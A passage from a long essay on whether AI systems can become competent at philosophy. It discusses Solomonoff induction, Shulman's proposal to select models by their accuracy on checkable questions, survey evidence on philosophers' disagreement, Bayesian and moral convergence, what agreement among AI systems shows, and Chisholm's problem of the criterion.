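But BonJour's argument is about everyone who reasons, including doctors and mathematicians, so it doesn't show that philosophers have a faculty that scientists lack. It supports exceptionalism about machines only if machines can succeed in science and mathematics without insight. That is plausible for some of mathematics. A system can propose thousands of proofs and let a computer find the valid ones, and neither has to see why the axioms are true. Philosophers have no such checker to make up for a lack of insight. BonJour's account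 also includes no test for distinguishing a system with insight from one that reaches the same answers without it.

### What scientists have and philosophers lack

Wei Dai argues, without appealing to a special faculty, that it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for science and philosophy, because people understand how science works much better and the two fields' methods look different. In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he says that science has a formal theory, Solomonoff induction, and that philosophy has nothing remotely like it.

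Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published the idea in 1964. Suppose observations arrive as a string of 0s and 1s. Each computer program whose output begins with the string so far gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. We then compare the total weight of the programs that output 0 next with the total for those that output 1.

For example, suppose the string is 010101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program alternates forever, so it predicts 0. A 20-bit program prints only 1s after the sixth digit, so it predicts 1. The short program has 1,024 times the weight of the long one, so the probability of 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

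No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce a given string. But it exactly describes a reasoner who prefers simple theories and learns from evidence, and mathematicians have proved that its predictions become accurate if any computable process generates the data. Mathematics likewise has formal logic and set theory. Wei Dai asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less, and why formal theories, human progress and AI ability have all come more easily in mathematics and natural science.

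An anti-exceptionalist can reply that historians don't have a formal theory of their work either, and that biologists made a lot of progress before Solomonoff published his theory of induction in 1964. So the lack of a formal theory doesn't show that philosophy differs in kind. But it does matter to a developer, because Solomonoff's reasoner succeeds by predicting the next observation, and Gettier's verdict that Smith doesn't know about the coins doesn't predict any observation that would settle whether the verdict is right.

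A commenter on the April post says that people get stuck in wrong answers more easily in philosophy because "reality doesn't push back". An engineer who miscalculates a load may see her bridge fall down, but a man can live by a false theory of the good life for fifty years and die satisfied. A sceptic quoted by Leiter Reports complains that philosophical theories keep returning after someone has supposedly refuted them. His example is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, which he says was no longer taken seriously until people became excited about AI. The theory of atoms also went in and out of fashion, but experiments in the early twentieth century convinced nearly all the remaining doubters.

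Williamson could answer that mathematicians don't have experiments to correct them either. But when a mathematician finds a gap in a proof, others usually agree that it is there. Philosophers find contradictions too, though they often disagree about which assumption to give up. This may be only a difference of degree, as Williamson would expect, but it affects how many mistakes a developer can find and correct during training.

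### Competence by default

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI systems may become good at philosophy without anyone aiming for it, because that is how people did. The argument can be set out like this:

1. People know the answers to some philosophical questions.
2. Evolution didn't select people for answering such questions correctly.
3. So people's philosophical ability is a by-product of something evolution did select, probably a general ability to reason.
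4. Developers who build AI systems that surpass humans in science will have to give them a similar general ability.
5. So those systems will probably also be able to answer philosophical questions correctly.

Bentham's Bulldog supports the first premise with examples such as the falsity of logical positivism and the existence of the external world. A critic might say that some philosophical truths, perhaps including moral ones, depend on human attitudes, which would explain why humans have access to them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain knowledge about whether God exists or what time is. But philosophers disagree on these questions, so a sceptic can deny that anyone knows the answers.

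The second premise is hard to dispute, and Williamson accepts it. The inference to the third is less secure. People also evolved to feel pain and affection and to need to get along with each other, which may have contributed to their moral knowledge. Culture also mattered, since a clever person raised without books or teachers would be unlikely to refute logical positivism.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Evolution produced a general ability by making creatures cope with a whole environment, while developers can reward a model for particular tasks. Early language models could write a passable sonnet but couldn't reliably multiply two four-digit numbers, though most people can learn to multiply and few can write a sonnet. Abilities that develop together in humans can therefore develop separately in a machine, or some can develop late. Developers may also aim for philosophical competence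 directly, as Bentham's Bulldog expects. That would help if they could recognise it, but the systems would then not have acquired it by default.

Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that better reasoning only makes a system's beliefs more coherent. A system might start with the belief that only the suffering of creatures that can talk matters. If it reasons well, it will notice that this excludes babies as well as pigs, but it may not be able to work out whether to drop the belief or accept that babies' suffering doesn't matter. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if reasoning improved only coherence, it would be hard to explain how people have learned as much philosophy as they have. Perhaps they learned it because their starting points were roughly right, and a system trained on human writing might inherit those, along with any mistakes that human philosophers share.

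Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim the argument is conclusive and could see things "going either way" for a system that surpasses humans generally. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models somewhere below PhD students and above most undergraduates.

### Six-fingered hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, posted in January 2024, Wei Dai gives a counterexample to the idea that abilities arrive together. Image generators could by then paint convincing faces and landscapes, but they often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai lists some likely causes, including that most hands in the training pictures are tiny and partly hidden. He argues that philosophy has similar problems but lacks what made the problems with hands fixable.

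| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Are good training examples scarce? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people quickly make more? | Yes, with a camera | No |
| Do people understand the principles? | Yes, hand anatomy | Not well |
| Can people easily spot a failure? | Yes | No |

Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Wei Dai's account would predict. In the meantime, some people told the generators to leave hands out, and the images had fewer hands, with those that remained drawn better. Developers can't similarly have a system leave philosophy out if Carlsmith is right that it already does some when it applies "honest" to a new kind of case.

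The comparison shows that an impressive system can be surprisingly bad at one thing, but it doesn't show that philosophy will be that thing. The table's last row is also a matter of degree, since people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But Wei Dai worries about systems that improve less than they appear to. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy, so their mistakes did little harm. He expected people to trust a system that seemed better, and to be hard to talk out of it.

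### Shulman's proposal

If nobody can check a system's philosophy directly, they might check how it forms beliefs about other things. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan for this by Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI:

1. Train several highly capable AI systems to form beliefs in different ways. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, and another might care more about simplicity. They might also differ in whether they trust judgements about cases more than general principles.
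2. Test them on questions with answers that people can check, in areas such as mathematics, physics and forecasting.
3. Ask the most accurate systems the questions whose answers nobody can check, perhaps combining the views of several of them.

The plan depends on a continuity assumption, that ways of forming beliefs that work better on checkable questions also tend to work better on uncheckable ones. Let *r* be the correlation between a system's accuracy on the two kinds of question. If accuracy on both follows a bell curve, a system that is 2 standard deviations above average on checkable questions will on average be 2*r* standard deviations above average on uncheckable ones. If *r* is 0.8, the plan selects a system that is on average 1.6 standard deviations above average at philosophy. If *r* is 0, the plan is no better than choosing at random, and if *r* is negative, it is worse.

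Williamson's view gives some reason to expect a high *r*, but nobody can measure it, because that would require the answers to the uncheckable questions. Researchers could get indirect evidence by choosing systems for their results in physics, say, and then testing them on a distant subject, such as predicting what historians will find in an archive that is about to open. If the systems that did best in physics did no better than the rest on the distant subject, it would be rash to trust them on ethics.

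Even if the correlation were high, a test made of checkable questions couldn't distinguish between some systems. Two systems might treat physics identically and get the same score on every checkable question, but disagree about whether a horrible implication refutes a moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog also mentions that success in checkable subjects may mostly come from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with. A system selected for preferring simple theories might then adopt a moral theory with a single principle and dismiss every objection.

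### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming problems, so these models give some evidence about whether skill at one kind of reasoning transfers to others. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 such models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved similarly at other tasks. They also trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Rewarding it for correct answers to problems it had worked through itself made it better at other tasks too, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. But those other tasks, such as science questions and planning, also mostly had checkable answers.

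The evidence is weaker for questions that have no answer to check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less often on unanswerable questions after training to reason at length, which suggests that some habits learned from mathematics are harmful elsewhere. A model that has only been given problems with solutions may learn to assume that every problem has one. Huang found smaller biases in moral verdicts when models reasoned more, but he compared the same models at different settings, so the improvement may have come from longer reasoning rather than from training on mathematics. A more direct test would be to give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and another the same amount of training in something else, then have experts judge both copies' philosophical arguments without knowing which was which.

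In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors. The release is strong evidence that a model can produce many new arguments. This weakens the worry that a model trained on human writing can only rearrange what people have already said, which is one reason for pessimism about AI doing philosophy.

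It is much weaker evidence about judgement. Suppose a model defines knowledge in a formal system and proves that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Lean can confirm that this follows from the definition. But a nervous student who gives the right date for a battle and thinks she is guessing may know the date without knowing that she does, so the definition may not describe knowledge, and Lean can't check whether it does. The manuscripts without formal proofs could be more informative about philosophy. If mathematicians checked them and found few mistakes, that would show the model could recognise a good argument without a computer to check it, at least in mathematics.

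### Philosophy by computing power

Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at the University of Cambridge, argued in October 2026 that AI systems will come to drive a significant part of philosophical research. He doesn't assume they will become much more capable. He accepts that their prose is often painful to read, that they dwell on minor technical points, and that there is no well-documented case of one solving a philosophical problem. But models have already disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and found a new algorithm for multiplying matrices, and he thinks this much originality is enough for them to drive philosophical research.

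Strohmaier's reason is that philosophical questions depend on each other across the whole subject. Someone working on a question in metaphysics may need results from the theory of meaning, epistemology and physics, which is more than one person can keep track of. AI systems could translate thousands of published theories into formal logic, look for conflicts between them and search for counterexamples. Results would improve as universities spent more on computing, so philosophy would become an expensive subject. He expects the most from areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where computers can check more of the work. In other areas, he thinks AI systems could at least help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium.

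This argument requires only that enough of philosophy is ordinary reasoning to give AI systems plenty of work. The difficult step is the translation into logic, because a system has to decide what a philosopher meant by words like "cause" or "know". Translation errors can also spread through the same connections between areas that make AI useful. If a system translates each theory correctly 95% of the time and a result depends on twenty theories, the chance that all twenty translations are correct is only about 36%, assuming independent errors. Comparing separate translations of the same theory by several systems would catch careless mistakes, but not a misreading that all the systems shared.

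## Whether ideal reasoners would agree on the answers

Even though careful thinkers can share a mistake, people tend to treat their agreement as a sign of truth, and a developer with no answer key may have little else to go on. Convergence is the agreement that reasoners would reach if they reasoned well enough for long enough. Four claims about it are easy to run together:

1. The question has an answer.
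2. Someone could know the answer.
3. Ideal reasoners would agree on it.
4. Their agreement would show that it is true.

Some questions have answers that nobody could know, such as whether Caesar died with an odd number of hairs.

Someone can also know an answer that ideal reasoners wouldn't agree on. Rosa knows that she didn't take the money from the till, because she remembers the evening well. Her colleagues know only that the money is missing and that she was alone with it. She can tell them what she remembers, but a thief would say the same thing, so they could reason perfectly and still doubt her.

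Finally, ideal reasoners can agree on a true answer without their agreement showing that it is true. Suppose the police forge a video of Viktor breaking into a shop, and Viktor really did break in. Flawless jurors who trusted the video would all convict him. They would be right, but they would also have convicted him if he had been innocent.

### What philosophers believe

Nobody can survey ideal reasoners, so most discussions start from actual philosophers. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey from late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly regular faculty in six English-speaking countries, along with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received the same 40 main questions and at least 10 of another 60. For each question they could accept an answer, lean towards it, endorse several answers or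 write in their own.

The table gives the most popular answers to five central questions. The first column of figures counts all respondents who accepted or leaned towards the answer in 2020. To measure change since their first survey in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers used a narrower group of leading departments and counted answers slightly differently, so the last two columns can be compared with each other but not with the first.

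| Question and leading answer | All, 2020 | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world: it exists and we can know about it | 79.5% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| God: atheism | 66.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Morality: there are moral facts | 62.1% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Free will: compatible with determinism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Mind: physical | 51.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% |

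Philosophers agree even less about which moral theory is right. Among those surveyed, 37% chose virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% chose deontology (which starts from duties), and 31% chose consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes). Some chose more than one.

All five leading answers gained support between the surveys, but each gained less than four percentage points. Even if these changes are real and continue at the same pace, compatibilism would need almost another century to reach 95%. Among people who answered both surveys, most of the net shifts were below 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, though switches in opposite directions would cancel out. Younger philosophers joining the departments seem to explain much of the difference between how departments changed and how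 individuals did. A view can therefore spread because departments hire people who already hold it, even if nobody has been persuaded.

It is also unclear whose agreement should count. Among those who picked a side, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists know the arguments best, but many may have chosen the subject because they already believed in God.

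About 80% of the survey's respondents described their orientation as analytic, and most of the questions come from that tradition. A broader survey might well find more disagreement.

### Why isn't there more agreement?

Chalmers had used the 2009 results in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He accepts that philosophers make progress, since they understand the arguments better and have found positions that nobody had thought of before. His complaint is that they haven't converged on the truth about the big questions to the extent that mathematicians and natural scientists have. The argument is short:

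1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions as much as those scientists have on theirs.
2. If so, they have not converged as much on *true* answers either.
3. So philosophers have converged less on the truth.

The second premise could be false if scientists had mostly converged on errors while philosophers had slowly converged on truths, but few people believe that. Chalmers supports the first premise by comparing two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems, of which mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and none of its problems has an answer that everyone accepts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians could solve, but better-matched lists probably wouldn't close the gap.

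Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophers can usually reject a premise without giving up much else. A mathematician who rejects an axiom to avoid a theorem loses much of mathematics, whereas a philosopher who rejects a premise about free will only has to defend a slightly odd claim. Arguments therefore refine rival positions without eliminating them. For example, utilitarians responded to cases in which lying would maximise happiness by developing versions of the theory that tell people to follow ordinary moral rules in daily life.

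One reply is that questions stop counting as philosophy once people find reliable ways of answering them, so the questions that remain will always look unsolved. Physics, psychology and linguistics were all once parts of philosophy and became separate fields in this way. Chalmers thinks there is something to this reply, but that it leaves out what most needs explaining, which is why the remaining questions have taken so long to answer. The new fields also left some of the old questions unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it is related to the body.

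Another reply is that philosophers do agree on negative results. The standard example is that knowledge isn't just justified true belief. Chalmers accepts this as progress on a smaller question, but the agreement may be weaker than he assumed in 2014. In the 2020 survey, 24% of the philosophers who answered the question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Some of them may understand "justified" so strictly that Smith's belief about the ten coins doesn't qualify, but they still don't accept the negative result.

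*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence on the big questions, even though philosophers have published more and more over the long term.

None of this shows that ideal reasoners would disagree, since people are far from ideal. Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician, argues that humans probably aren't clever enough to answer the big questions. He reasons that our lack of progress suggests we aren't far above the intelligence required, and that it would be a strange coincidence if we were only just at it. Chalmers replies that we seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of questions in mathematics and science, so the coincidence wouldn't be so strange. He thinks that someone who knew all the fundamental facts about nature and reasoned ideally could work out the philosophical truths too. He suggests that if humans can't, they might build artificial minds that can.

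### Would agreement be a good sign?

Chalmers assumes that agreement on the truth would be a success. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, doubts that an ideal community of philosophers would agree, at least in some areas of philosophy.

Helton imagines two communities, each with thousands of members at any time and a history of centuries or more. In one, nearly everyone gives the same answers to the central questions, such as what we can know and how we should live, and they argue only about the details. In the other, the members never settle on anything for long, and some of them argue that mountains don't exist. She thinks something must be wrong with the community that agrees, while the other might be ideal.

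Helton still distrusts the first community when she imagines everyone in it thinking freely, so she doesn't think her distrust comes from suspecting that someone is enforcing its doctrines. She also doesn't think it comes from a preference for the familiar, because many philosophers find their own disagreements embarrassing and would like the subject to change.

She then argues that either the intuition is right, or a flourishing community could agree in some way we can't imagine. In the second case, she thinks the best explanation of why we can't imagine it would be that our methods are completely unsuited to philosophy, however well we use them. Leonardo da Vinci could at least sketch a flying machine, but we can't describe even roughly how better thought experiments would lead everyone to the same view of free will. She finds this conclusion, which she calls primitivism, so unappealing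 that she prefers to give up convergence as an ideal.

That is a weak reason, because an unappealing view can be true. Primitivism may not be that bleak either, since astronomers in Comte's day had no suitable method for learning what stars are made of and soon found one. The intuition about the communities is also open to doubt. Nearly every large community that has agreed for centuries about how to live has punished dissenters, so we may go on distrusting such agreement even in a story where nobody is punished. Mathematicians have agreed for over two thousand years that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody thinks their agreement is a bad sign.

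Helton's case is stronger when she questions what philosophers want. Chalmers thinks that many parts of philosophy aim primarily at truth, but Robert Nozick wrote that he didn't think it important even for him to believe the explanations in his own book. In the 2020 survey, 56% of respondents chose understanding as philosophy's most important aim, 42% chose truth or knowledge, and some chose both. People can understand a problem better without agreeing on the answer. But someone who has to decide whether to switch off a machine that might be conscious needs an answer as well as a good understanding of the options.

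### When Bayesian reasoners converge

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner should change her confidence in response to evidence, so it can help show when such reasoners would agree. The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a reasoner learns evidence E,

New odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction measures how strongly E supports H. If E is twice as likely when H is true as when H is false, observing E doubles the odds of H.

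Suppose Ada thinks H is 90% likely and Ben thinks it is 10% likely, so their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. They hear ten arguments, and both think each one doubles the odds of H. Both therefore multiply their odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ada's odds are then 9,216 to 1 and Ben's are about 114 to 1, so both are more than 99% sure of H.

Now suppose Ben thinks that each argument halves the odds instead. After ten arguments his odds are 1 to 9,216.

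| Arguments heard | Ada | Ben, if each doubles his odds | Ben, if each halves his odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 78.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.1% | 0.01% |

In both cases, Ada and Ben start from very different points, hear the same arguments and follow the same rule. If they agree on what counts as support, their starting points hardly matter in the end, but if they disagree about that, further discussion drives them apart. Helton cites Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who pointed out in 2010 that some Bayesian reasoners with different starting points never converge.

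Agreeing on what counts as support isn't quite enough either. If Ben starts with a probability of exactly 0, his odds are 0, and doubling them any number of times leaves them at 0. New evidence also has to keep coming and favouring the same side, since ten restatements of the same argument should count about as much as one.

Philosophers disagree about which evidence supports which view. Suppose neuroscientists explain another piece of human behaviour without mentioning experience. A physicalist may take this as evidence that the mind is nothing more than the brain. A dualist, who thinks experience is something extra, may reply that she predicted this, because the explanation left experience out. Each such discovery could then make both more confident.

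Scientists have ways of settling disagreements about what counts as evidence. If two doctors disagree about whether a blood test is evidence of a disease, they can try it on patients they already know have the disease and on others they know don't. A physicalist and a dualist can't do the same, because they would need minds they already know are purely physical and others they know aren't.

In the 2020 survey, 70% of philosophers said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% said that they can't. If the majority is right, reasoners might not converge even if none of them made a mistake. In Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium, most pairs with different starting commitments also reached different positions.

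### Answers without a stopping signal

Even reasoners who were guaranteed to reach the right answer might not know when they had reached it. Wei Dai makes this point in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* by comparing philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's general Turing machine, a computer that may keep editing its output forever.

An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has to print its answer and stop, so it can solve fewer problems.

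For example, suppose the problem is to say whether some program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary Turing machine can solve this for every program. A general Turing machine can do it easily:

1. Print "no".
2. Run the program.
3. If the program stops, change the answer to "yes".

The machine changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. One program it could be given checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If the machine has shown "no" for a million years on this program, that answer may be final, or the program may be about to find such a number.

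Even after agreeing for a thousand years, philosophers would likewise not know whether they had finished, because someone might still come up with a new argument. Helton's community therefore has a reason to keep some dissenters even if its answers are all true.

The comparison may overstate how reliable philosophy is. We can prove that the machine will reach the right answer because we know how it works, but nobody has shown that philosophers will ever stop changing their minds, or that they would settle on the right answer if they did. Wei Dai says only that philosophy *may* be able to solve any problem. He would like people to understand philosophy well enough to know what it is doing, and until then he suggests protecting the people and institutions that do it.

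### Moral convergence

Derek Parfit hoped that people would converge in ethics. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles: Kant's ethics, consequentialism, and contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain. He also thought that people who knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs. Parfit believed that there are moral truths and that people can recognise them by thinking, and deep disagreement under these ideal conditions would have cast doubt on that ability.

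Parfit also described the best-known problem case, a man who cares about his future pain like anyone else, except for pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man was plainly irrational. Sharon Street argued in 2009 that such a man could be perfectly coherent and know all the facts, and would then be making no mistake. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. Another is a Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose other values all fit with this.

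Parfit could answer that these people aren't ideal reasoners, because an ideal reasoner would see that agony is just as bad on a Tuesday. But if being ideal includes seeing the moral truth, ideal reasoners agree by definition, and their agreement isn't evidence for anything. If being ideal requires only coherence and knowledge of the ordinary facts, these people qualify, and ideal reasoners don't all agree. Parfit needs a standard in between, such as a test for distorting influences that doesn't mention the moral truth. He can also point out that no actual person seems to be indifferent to future Tuesdays, so humans might still converge even if not all possible reasoners would.

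McGrath has criticised the assumption that reasoners must converge if there are moral truths. If she is right, moral truths could exist even if some eccentric reasoners disagreed about them, but such disagreement would make it harder to explain how anyone could know those truths.

Joe Carlsmith suspects that the way we extend concepts to new cases may be contingent, meaning that we could have extended them differently without making a mistake. Suppose someone copies an AI system that has promised to keep a secret, and we ask whether the copy has promised too. Everyone so far has learned the word "promise" from beings who don't get copied, so two communities with the same past could answer differently and both still have a workable practice of promising. If many moral questions about new technology are like this, reasoners could agree about every familiar case and still disagree about most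 future ones.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They argue that today's moral agreement is weak evidence that this will happen. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, for instance, but these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who wants people to get what they want can both support a vaccine. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to fill the future with undifferentiated bliss, which the second might find worthless.

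People also conform under pressure. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after the American government pressed the Church to give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moral progress isn't much better evidence that ideal reasoners would agree, because we measure it by values we got from the same history. Some of that progress also depended on protests by the people being mistreated, and mistreated animals such as chickens can't protest.

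Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. If each takes one-metre steps in random directions, the typical distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*) metres, which is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. But if something pulls both walkers even slightly towards the same spot, the distance stops growing. Parfit thought that moral reasons exert such a pull. The comparison illustrates how people's moral views would diverge if he were wrong, but it isn't evidence against him.

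Better advice from AI would remove disagreements that come from factual mistakes or bad logic. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to let people reflect vastly more than they can now, but they doubt that this will lead everyone to agree. People may start from different values, choose different ways of reflecting, and rely on AI advisers with different training. Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope that some people will converge on the right view and then trade with the others. For example, people who care about distant galaxies could leave the Earth to those who care about it, without either group persuading the other.

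### When AI systems agree

Suppose five AI systems from different companies all say that a copied system is bound by the original's promises. If they had reached this answer independently, and each was right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, someone who had started out thinking both answers equally likely should put the odds that the systems are right at 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

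But the companies train their systems on much of the same text. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five are repeating a common source, which is itself right 80% of the time. The probability that all five agree on the right answer is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.375. The probability that they agree on the wrong one is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.020. The odds that their shared answer is right fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 18 to 1. If the chance of a common source is 50%, they fall to less than 6 to 1, not much better than the 4 to 1 for a single system. These figures are invented, but they show how even a small chance of copying can make agreement much weaker evidence.

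Systems from separate companies can also make the same mistake without sharing any text. If the companies' raters all prefer confident and inoffensive answers, training will push the systems toward such answers. Ada and Ben's case raises the further worry that systems that learned what counts as a good argument from the same books would converge even if the books were wrong about it.

A commenter on Wei Dai's essay proposed a weaker kind of agreement, in which the systems can give different answers as long as each finds the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous to adopt. This is easier to achieve, and it would catch a mistake that only one system made. But systems with the same blind spot would probably accept the mistakes it causes.

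Agreement between systems would be more impressive if one of them had been trained on text containing no philosophy. Researchers could also give several systems opposing views, let them argue, and check whether they came to agree. Agreement on a claim that most of the training text denies would also be harder to explain as copying, at least if the systems gave reasons that experts hadn't seen before and couldn't easily answer.

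Disagreement between AI systems is easier to interpret than agreement. If two systems give incompatible answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, whatever text they were trained on. If systems trained on nearly the same text still disagree after a long exchange of arguments, that text probably doesn't settle the question. A user who asked only one system wouldn't find this out.

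## Specifying philosophical competence without a theory of correct philosophy

When two AI systems give incompatible answers, a user still has to work out which of them is the better philosopher. A developer who wants to build a good one has much the same problem, since there is no agreed standard to build towards. Here is the worry as an argument:

1. To build a good philosopher on purpose, or to recognise one, developers need a criterion of good philosophy.
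2. Such a criterion would have to be a theory of correct philosophy.
3. Nobody has a theory of correct philosophy.
4. So developers can't build a good philosopher on purpose, and wouldn't recognise one if they built it by luck.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute, but the conclusion must be too strong, because the same reasoning would imply that no university has ever hired a philosopher knowing that they were good at philosophy.

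### Meno's question and Chisholm's apples

The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates and a young aristocrat called Meno fail to define virtue. Meno then asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would know if he found it.

Socrates responds with a geometry lesson. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks an enslaved boy, who has never studied geometry, for a square with twice the area. The boy suggests doubling the sides, but that gives 16 square feet instead of 8. He tries three feet and gets 9. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on it has the right area. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul was remembering what it had learned before his birth. A simpler explanation is that the boy could count squares, which let him reject two wrong answers before he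 knew the right one. Someone looking for an answer needs a way to test candidates, and that can be much less than a theory.

Philosophers can test some candidate answers too. Gettier's readers could reject the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief without having a better one. But they did so by judging that Smith, in Gettier's example, doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and a sceptic can ask how they tested that judgement.

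Roderick Chisholm, who invented the case of the sheep in the field, discussed this difficulty in a 1973 lecture, *The Problem of the Criterion*. To sort good apples from bad ones, you need a criterion, such as firmness. But to check that firm apples are good, you need some apples you already know are good. Similarly, we seem to need a criterion of knowledge to decide what we know, and examples of knowledge to find that criterion.

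Chisholm thought people could respond in three ways. Sceptics say that nobody can find either a criterion of knowledge or clear cases of it without already having the other. Methodists start with a criterion, as empiricists do when they say that all knowledge comes from the senses, and use it to judge what counts as knowledge. Particularists start with clear cases, such as knowing that one has hands, and look for a criterion that fits them. Chisholm was a particularist. He objected that methodists have nothing to support such a sweeping criterion, and that strict empiricism would rule out much of what people obviously know. He admitted that his own approach begs the question against the sceptic, but he thought nobody could avoid begging some question.

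A developer faces the same choice. A methodist AI system trained in Vienna in 1930 would probably have applied the verification criterion and dismissed most of ethics. A particularist developer would instead collect clear examples of good philosophy, such as Gettier's paper, and of bad philosophy, such as "cruelty is wrong because it is illegal." Chisholm's reasons for preferring cases apply here too, since people are surer that Gettier's paper is good philosophy than of any general account of why it is good. This approach becomes difficult when the system has to go beyond the examples.

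### Judging without a theory

Premise 2 is false as it stands, because people assess many things without a full theory of them. Chess players can tell a strong position from a weak one, although nobody has worked out whether White can force a win from the start. Judges assess legal arguments, although philosophers of law still disagree about what law is. English speakers hear that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule and linguists have no complete grammar of English. An editor can likewise reject a philosophy paper for an obvious fallacy without a theory of correct philosophy.

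Chess, law and grammar, however, have ways of settling doubtful cases. A chess player who misjudges positions loses games. The highest court's ruling stands even if the court reasoned badly. Speakers largely determine what is grammatical by how they talk, so "a red big ball" would be correct English if everyone came to say it. Agreement among philosophers would not settle whether Smith knows about the coins, because they might all be wrong.

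Examples alone also leave a lot open, as Saul Kripke showed in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Now someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic replies that you have always used "plus" to mean quus, so you should say 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both rules, so your past answers can't show that he is wrong.

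Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus rather than quus. A developer has the more practical problem of working out which rule a system will learn from a finite set of examples. This isn't very worrying for arithmetic, because quus is a bizarre rule and anyone can check large sums with a calculator. It is more worrying when two natural rules agree on every past example.

Until the 1980s, every example of a "mother" fitted both "the woman who gives birth" and "the woman who provides the egg", because the same woman always did both. Then doctors learned to transfer an embryo made with one woman's egg to another woman's womb. In 1990 the British Parliament decided that the mother is the woman who gives birth. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California chose a woman who had provided the egg over the one who had given birth, because the first woman had intended to bring the child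 into the world and raise it. Even with a perfect record of how people had used "mother" before 1980, no one could have worked out which decision was right.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers can recognise good philosophy in familiar cases without a theory, but they need some way to decide how to extend those judgments to unfamiliar cases, and deciding that is a large part of what they wanted the system for. People have proposed several substitutes for a theory.

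### Copying good philosophers

One substitute for a theory of correct philosophy is imitation. Carlsmith recommends collecting excellent examples of philosophical reasoning and training on them. He especially wants examples from practice, in which someone has to extend a concept or principle to a case they face, rather than the broad theoretical arguments of most academic papers.

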